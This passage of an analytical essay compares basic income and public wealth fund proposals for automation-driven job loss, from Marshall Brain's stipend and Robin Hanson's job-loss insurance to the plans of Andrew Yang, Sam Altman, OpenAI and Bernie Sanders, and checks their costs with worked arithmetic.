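This is close to what Robin Hanson, the economist who dismissed robots as a distraction, has recommended. When Hughes contrasted him with Brain in 2003, he summed up Hanson's advice as to invest in the stock market and live off the dividends. Hanson was writing about uploads, human minds copied into computers, which he expected to drive wages down to subsistence level. He thought society would become so rich that even a small, diversified portfolio would support someone comfortably. If many people had failed to invest, he preferred to tax uploads and compensate the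 losers rather than ban the technology.

Hanson later proposed a form of insurance in *robots took most jobs insurance*, a post on Overcoming Bias. A seller would take a broad investment, such as a global index fund, and split it into two claims. One pays out only if machines suddenly take most jobs by a certain date, and the other pays out otherwise. Suppose a share of the fund costs $100 and investors see a 5 percent chance of mass job loss. If they expect the share to be worth the same either way, the first claim would sell for about $5 and the second for about $95. Workers would buy the $5 claims, which would turn into whole shares if the mass job loss happened.

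Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But that would replace only one year's wages, and the job would be gone for good. A worker would need $600,000 in assets to withdraw $30,000 every year at a 5 percent rate, and insurance for that amount would cost about $6,000 a year. The insurance would cost less if robots made the assets much more valuable.

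His suggested trigger is also too strict for Brain's scenario. The insurance would pay if the share of adults in the labor force fell below 10 percent within ten years. If robots took half of all jobs and everyone who lost one stopped looking for work, the US figure would still be about 30 percent, and the insurance would pay nothing. A looser trigger would fix this but make the insurance more expensive.

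The deeper disagreement is about whom people can rely on. A reader asked why the insurance would pay out if the owners of the machines had taken over the government. A reply on Overcoming Bias said that capitalists tend to enforce property rights, so owning capital is safer than counting on "the goodness of voters". Terrafoam supports this distrust of government, but property is safe only if courts and police protect it. Someone also has to buy the assets, and low-paid workers often have nothing to invest. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy them for their employees and cities for their citizens. If a government did this for everyone, the result would resemble Brain's national mutual fund.

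### Virtual jobs and a maximum wage

In 2014, Brain proposed a plan between the stipend and the Australia Project. The central account would collect the wages for jobs that machines had taken over, so people would share in what automation produced without owning the machines.

Brain began with wages. He imagined a million workers, of whom the top 1 percent averaged $10 million a year and everyone else averaged $30,000. If a maximum wage cut the top average to $1 million, the others could earn $120,000 each for about the same total payroll. But $10 million is far more than the top 1 percent earn on average. An article Brain quoted in his Mars book put their average at $1.3 million. Cutting that to $1 million would give the other workers only about $3,000 more each.

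Brain then noted that Oregon and New Jersey required attendants to pump gas. Applying the same rule everywhere would create hundreds of thousands of jobs that nobody wanted and that machines had made unnecessary. He therefore proposed virtual jobs, which would exist only on paper. Each gas station would pay wages for several imaginary attendants into the central account. Companies that automated real jobs would keep those jobs on the payroll and send the wages to the same account.

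This amounts to a tax on automation equal to the full wage. Suppose a store pays a clerk $30,000 a year and a robot could do the same work for $10,000. If the store bought the robot and also had to pay the clerk's wage to the central account, its costs would rise to $40,000, so it would keep the clerk and the account would get nothing. Companies would automate only when a robot produced enough extra to cover its own cost. A payment of $15,000 would work better, since the store would still save $5,000. In 2003 Brain had dismissed taxing robotic labor, and a full-wage tax would discourage the automation he wanted people to welcome.

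New companies would also be a problem. A store that opened with only robots would have no former clerks on its payroll, so it could undercut older stores and drive them out of business, ending their virtual payrolls too. The government could require every store to have a certain number of virtual employees, as Brain suggests for gas stations. That is harder when a new kind of business replaces an old one. Netflix displaced Blockbuster without automating the clerks' jobs, so a regulator would have to guess how many virtual employees a streaming service should pay.

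Even if companies automated 50 million jobs and kept paying $30,000 a year for each, the account would collect $1.5 trillion a year. That is about $4,700 for each of the 319 million Americans in 2014.

Brain ended the essay by calling for a worldwide basic income, which he named Heaven on Earth. Hanson had a point when he complained that Ford's basic income was only for the American poor, and the complaint also applies to Brain's 2003 plan. Brain had said in the FAQ that everyone on the planet should ideally get $25,000. Paying that to 7 billion people would have cost $175 trillion a year, more than twice what the world produced in 2014.

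### What the 2015 book changed

Brain reprinted most of the 2014 essay in *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015), but he presented turning automated jobs into virtual ones as "another option" instead of a settled part of the plan. He left out his long list of funding sources, including the national mutual fund. He added that the fracking boom could have started a national fund like Alaska's.

Brain also kept the figure at $25,000 "in today's dollars". Inflation would have raised the 2003 target to about $32,000 by then, so leaving the number unchanged cut its real value by more than a fifth.

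Brain's expectations of what would happen afterwards changed more. He now saw the basic income as a response to unemployment in the years before superintelligent robots took over the planet. He thought these robots might connect people's brains to pleasant simulations, upload their minds, or move everyone into luxurious zones as dense as New York City, which would fit the whole world population into an area the size of Texas. He cited the Australia Project from *Manna* as an example of such a zone. In *Manna*, people buy the land and make the rules, but here the robots decide where people live.

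Brain expected the robots to treat people well because he thought they would conclude from logic and human knowledge that evil is wrong. But knowing what people consider evil does not give a machine a reason to avoid it. Brain himself observes that humans often understand what is right and do something else.

### Whether the plan is socialist

In the FAQ, Brain answered the charge that his proposal was socialism. He wrote that he was a capitalist who had started three businesses, and quoted a dictionary that defines socialism as collective or government ownership of the means of producing and distributing goods. He said his proposal "has nothing to do with government or collective ownership".

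That is true of a tax-funded stipend, which would require very high taxes but leave private owners running their companies. It is not true of the national mutual fund in Brain's original essay, which would take its shares without paying for them. His alternative, based on retained profits, could give the fund much more than a 20 percent stake. If investors put $1 million into a company and it kept $9 million in profits, the fund might end up with 90 percent of the shares.

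Brain could reply that citizens would own the fund as individuals, much as workers own a pension fund. But companies would have to take part, and he does not say whether citizens could sell their stakes or who would vote the fund's shares. The fund would work much like a tax on dividends if nobody voted them, but if the government did, it could influence almost every large company in the country.

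The Australia Project fits the dictionary definition much better, because 4GC owns everything on behalf of its members. It differs from Soviet communism in that people join voluntarily, the company pays for its land, and the robots make whatever members order. It is more like an enormous kibbutz, an Israeli community whose members traditionally shared their property. The FAQ defends only the stipend, so Brain did not strictly contradict himself, but he was recommending both the stipend and the project.

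He also moved away from the capitalism he had defended. In the FAQ he promised that people would be free to earn whatever they could, but by 2014 he wanted a maximum wage and rules to make the concentration of wealth impossible. In the preface to *Imagining Elon Musk's Million-Person Mars Colony*, he recalled a headline about capitalism collapsing with nothing arising to replace it, and offered his own economic system to fill that gap.

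## How later basic income proposals compare

Brain never settled whether to pay citizens out of taxes or make them part owners of the machines, and later advocates of a basic income disagree on this too. Andrew Yang chose taxes in his 2020 presidential campaign. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, chose ownership in a 2021 essay, as did OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. None of them promised anything close to the $25,000 a year that Brain proposed.

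### A tax-funded $1,000 a month

Yang, a businessman who ran for the Democratic nomination, wanted to pay $1,000 a month to every citizen over 18, starting in January 2021. His campaign's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang2020) warned that one in three American workers were at risk of losing their jobs to technology within 12 years, too quickly for new jobs to replace the lost ones. This is close to Brain's first premise. But Yang considered $12,000 a year "barely enough to live on in many places" and expected people to keep working.

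Paying 253 million adults would have cost about $253 billion a month, as the Center for Public Integrity calculated, or $3 trillion a year. Yang named four sources of money:

1. The government was spending $500 billion to $600 billion a year on welfare, food stamps, disability benefits and similar programs, and people would choose between those benefits and the cash. Yang expected to save another $100 billion to $200 billion on health care, prisons and homelessness.
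2. A value added tax (VAT) of 10 percent would raise $800 billion. Businesses pay a VAT on the value they add at each stage of production, and they pass much of it on in their prices.
3. The payments would make the economy grow, which would bring in $800 billion to $900 billion in additional taxes.
4. Taxes on high earners, financial transactions and carbon emissions would cover the rest.

Even at face value, the first three funding sources in Andrew Yang's plan total at most $2.5 trillion, so the last would have to raise at least $500 billion. The VAT would cover only about a quarter of the cost. Pomerleau, in *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, was among those who doubted that a tax of that size could fund the payment.

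The third source has the same weakness as Brain's multiplier. Yang relied on a Roosevelt Institute projection that the payments would enlarge the economy by about $2.5 trillion, but the institute's researchers had assumed the government would borrow the money. When they assumed that taxes would pay for it, they projected growth of less than 3 percent or none at all. And since American governments collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes, $2.5 trillion in growth would bring in little more than $600 billion.

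Most people would still have gained, since someone would have had to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods before the VAT canceled out the dividend. The poorest would have gained least. A mother with $900 a month in food stamps and cash aid would have gained $100 by switching. One with $1,200 a month would have kept her benefits, received no dividend, and paid the VAT on everything except staples such as groceries and clothing. Retirees would have done much better, because Yang, unlike Brain, let them keep their Social Security pensions on top of the dividend.

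### Shares in companies and a tax on land

Altman (2021), in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He therefore proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, paid in new shares, and on the value of land, paid in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and money to every citizen over 18.

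Altman starts with $50 trillion in US companies and $30 trillion in private land. He assumes that both will double in value within ten years and that the tax will lower their value by 15 percent, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Only about $5,000 would be cash. The rest would be shares, which people would have to sell to pay rent. Each sale would return some ownership to those who could afford to invest.

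A fall of 15 percent is probably too small. Investors who want to earn 5 percent a year from land will pay $100,000 for a plot that rents for $5,000. If they also owe a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of the price, they need rent equal to 7.5 percent of it, so they will pay only about $67,000. If land and shares both fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700. Altman expected AI to bring faster growth, which could make up the difference.

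Altman also imagined a world in which the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halved every two years, so the same payment would buy more and more. The tax economist William Gale questioned this at a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), pointing out that a haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago and that health care and education also depend heavily on human contact. Altman told the same audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic ones were "probably bad". So far he has been right about both. Software could read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, as he predicted, but US consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since he published the essay.

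### Public funds that own part of the AI industry

By July 2025, Altman preferred to give everyone "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", according to MishTalk. He imagined giving each person a trillion tokens a year to use or sell. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, so this would be a claim on AI computing time. The tokens resemble the credits in the Australia Project, except that people could sell them.

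In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a more conventional plan, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI named no amount, and Tech Policy Press criticized the mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". At a 5 percent annual payout, each trillion dollars in the fund would provide about $150 a year per American.

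Sanders made a more specific proposal on June 18, 2026, when he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

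That would use up the whole $350 billion payout, leaving nothing for the housing, education and health care that Sanders also wants to fund. A more serious problem is that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Roll Call notes that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half and collect the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US corporations, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If the AI companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, each American would get about $200.

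Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In August, the Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). But the general idea has supporters in both parties. President Donald Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and he has discussed government stakes with AI companies.

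### How large the payments are

The table compares these plans with the stipend, showing each payment as a share of GDP per head to allow for growth and inflation. GDP per head was roughly $39,500 in 2003, $64,000 in 2020, $71,000 in 2021 and $93,000 in 2026.

| Plan | Yearly payment | Share of GDP per head | Recipients | Funding | Benefits replaced | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's stipend (2003) | $25,000 | 63% | Every citizen | Many sources, mainly robot productivity and concentrated wealth | Social Security and poverty programs | At once, rising over one to two decades |
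| Yang's Freedom Dividend (2020) | $12,000 | 19% | Citizens over 18 | VAT, other taxes, savings and growth | Most aid, for people who choose the cash; pensions stay | In full from January 2021 |
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | $13,500 after ten years, mostly in shares | 19% | Citizens over 18 | 2.5% yearly tax on large companies and land | None specified | Small at first, full rate after 50% GDP growth |
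| OpenAI's public wealth fund (2026) | Not specified | Unknown | Every citizen | Investment returns | None specified | Not specified |
| Sanders bill (2026) | About $1,000 | 1% | Everyone in America | Dividends on half the stock of large AI companies | None | After the fund receives its stock |

Altman's figure is for about 2031, when GDP per head may be around $110,000, so his payment would be closer to 12 percent of it. The gap between Brain's proposal and the others is wider for families with children. Yang would have paid a couple with two children $24,000, or about 37 percent of GDP per head, while Brain would have paid the same family $100,000, or about 250 percent.

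Brain's stipend was enough to live on, at almost three times the official 2003 poverty line of about $9,000 a year for a single person. Yang's $12,000 was slightly below the 2020 line of $12,760. Someone who lost a job could not live on it for long without other help, which makes it a weak answer to the mass unemployment Yang predicted. The Sanders dividend is smaller still, about the same share of GDP per head as the $500 check Brain wanted to start with in 2004.

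Despite the similarities, there is no good evidence that Brain influenced these plans. He is not among the 33 people Altman thanks for reviewing his drafts. Yang's campaign traced basic income to Thomas Paine, Martin Luther King Jr. and Milton Friedman. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites Martin Ford's book and Altman's essay but nothing by Brain. Brain did not claim to have invented the main idea these plans share, and wrote in "Robotic Freedom" that several people had already proposed a national mutual fund.

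### Taxing income or holding shares

Yang argued for a VAT because a government cannot collect income tax from robots or software. It can tax their owners' profits, but as Altman notes, companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. A share price is harder to hide. Taking shares also lets the public benefit from a company that is growing fast but not yet profitable, although people cannot spend that gain until the company pays dividends or someone sells the shares.

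At the GovAI seminar, Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but expected people to avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. He suggested taxing what the rich spend instead. In his own research, a VAT combined with a basic income took more from the rich and gave more to the poor than the income tax does. He rejected a robot tax for nearly the same reason Brain gave in 2003, pointing out that a washing machine also saves labor.

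The proposals also differ in what a public fund would own. The Sanders fund would hold only AI companies, but competition might force them to sell their services cheaply, and the gains would then go to the stores, banks and hospitals that use AI. A fund with shares in every corporation, as Brain proposed, would benefit either way. Altman's fund would be nearly as broad because it would tax all companies above a certain size. Including land is useful because robots can build more houses but not more beachfront, and landowners could end up with much of what everyone else saves.

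Brain left open who would vote his fund's shares. Altman would put shares in people's own accounts. Sanders would have a seven-member commission vote them, so that the public could stop AI developments that would harm it, including those that would cause widespread job losses. But the commission would also manage the public's dividends, so if it stopped an AI company from replacing a million workers, it would protect their wages but might reduce everyone's dividend.

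### Paying before or after people lose their jobs

Yang's plan would have paid the full amount before the job losses he predicted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would wait until AI had permanently reduced the demand for labor by a large amount. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that long-term income support would probably be necessary in that case, and suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

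Korinek and Juelfs recommend a middle course, in which governments set up a small basic income now and raise it automatically in line with income that does not come from work. They consider labor economically redundant when a machine can do a person's work for less than the person needs to survive. No one could then live on wages, and in 2022 the median American family had savings worth only about two years of income. Starting now would give governments a working system before people needed it, without having to guess when that would be.

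How well this works depends on growth. Workers still receive a little over half of US business income. If wages disappeared and total income stayed the same, non-labor income would slightly more than double, and a $1,000 basic income would rise to about $2,100. It would reach $21,000 only if total income also grew tenfold. Korinek and Juelfs think growth on that scale is possible once machines can do all work. But if AI replaced workers without making the country much richer, the payment would stay far too small, and legislators would have to raise it themselves.

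Altman tied his full tax rate to GDP, which is a worse signal. He said GDP had taken 13 years to grow by 50 percent, but that is true only without adjusting for inflation. Nominal GDP has risen by roughly 40 percent since early 2021, with more than half of the increase coming from higher prices. The full tax could therefore soon take effect even if AI had displaced no one.

Workers also lose political power when they lose their jobs. People whose work is essential can strike, and a government that depends on taxing their wages has a reason to keep them prosperous. In "Manna", the unemployed have neither advantage, and the government puts them in dormitories. This is a reason to create a payment or a public fund before workers lose their jobs, even if most of the money comes later.

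The source of the money would also have to change. Korinek and Juelfs favor taxes on land, pollution and windfall gains from automation. They argue that a land tax does little economic harm because the amount of land is fixed. In a later paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. But if AI systems eventually used most of the economy's resources, human consumption would be too small a share of the economy to raise enough revenue, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Yang's VAT would therefore suit the early part of the transition better than a fully automated economy.

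### Paying everyone or only people in need

According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, critics of Yang's plan argued that targeted aid already works and that sending everyone $1,000 a month would be extremely expensive and might even increase inequality. Korinek and Juelfs agree that targeting is more efficient for now. They calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would take almost all of the federal government's revenue.

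Targeted payments save less money as more people need help. In a town of 100 adults, ten of whom have no income, giving those ten $12,000 a year each costs $120,000, while paying everyone costs $1.2 million. If 90 have no income, the targeted program costs $1.08 million, nearly as much as the universal one. Korinek and Juelfs add that investment income is much harder for governments to check than wages, so means tests would also become less reliable as income shifts from wages to investments.

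Supporters of universal payments reply that even today the difference in cost is smaller than it looks. Under a negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000 and ends up with $17,000. A universal payment of $12,000, combined with a 50 percent tax on the first $24,000 of earnings, leaves the same person with $17,000 too. The government pays out and collects far more money under the universal version, but each worker's final income is the same under both.

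The choice then depends on who should pay and on how the program treats people. Under this negative income tax, a cleaner loses half of each extra dollar. The government could instead fund the universal payment with a tax on the rich, which would leave the cleaner with more. Yang also argued that people feel no shame about a check that everyone gets, and that no one has to keep their earnings low to qualify. But a universal payment needs higher taxes on everyone else, and a legislature that will not approve them may pay the poor less than targeted aid would. Gale would keep existing aid, add a basic income, and supplement low wages, so poor people would not have to choose between programs.

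Some writers would make the payment conditional on community service or other useful activity. Korinek and Juelfs oppose this unless work benefits other people or workers underestimate how much it benefits them, and they doubt a society could agree on when either condition holds. They point out that losing a job harms people's health and families, while retirement on average makes people happier. They attribute part of the difference to the belief that retirees have earned their rest, and they hope people will come to see the end of work the same way.

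### One country or the world

All the plans in the table would pay only Americans. If an American company's AI took over the work of an accountant in Kenya, the accountant would get nothing, while people in Vermont would collect a dividend from the company. OpenAI wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, but its fund would be for US citizens.

Korinek and Juelfs argue that a basic income should include everyone in the world. They calculate that even $100 a year for each of 7.9 billion people would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable corporations together earned in 2021. The $100 is a tiny fraction of Brain's $25,000, though it would make a real difference to the poorest. No government can tax the whole world to pay for it. Many countries would also need reliable records of their residents and a way to pay them, and dictators might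 keep the money. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that countries and companies that profit from AI could begin with charity and development aid.
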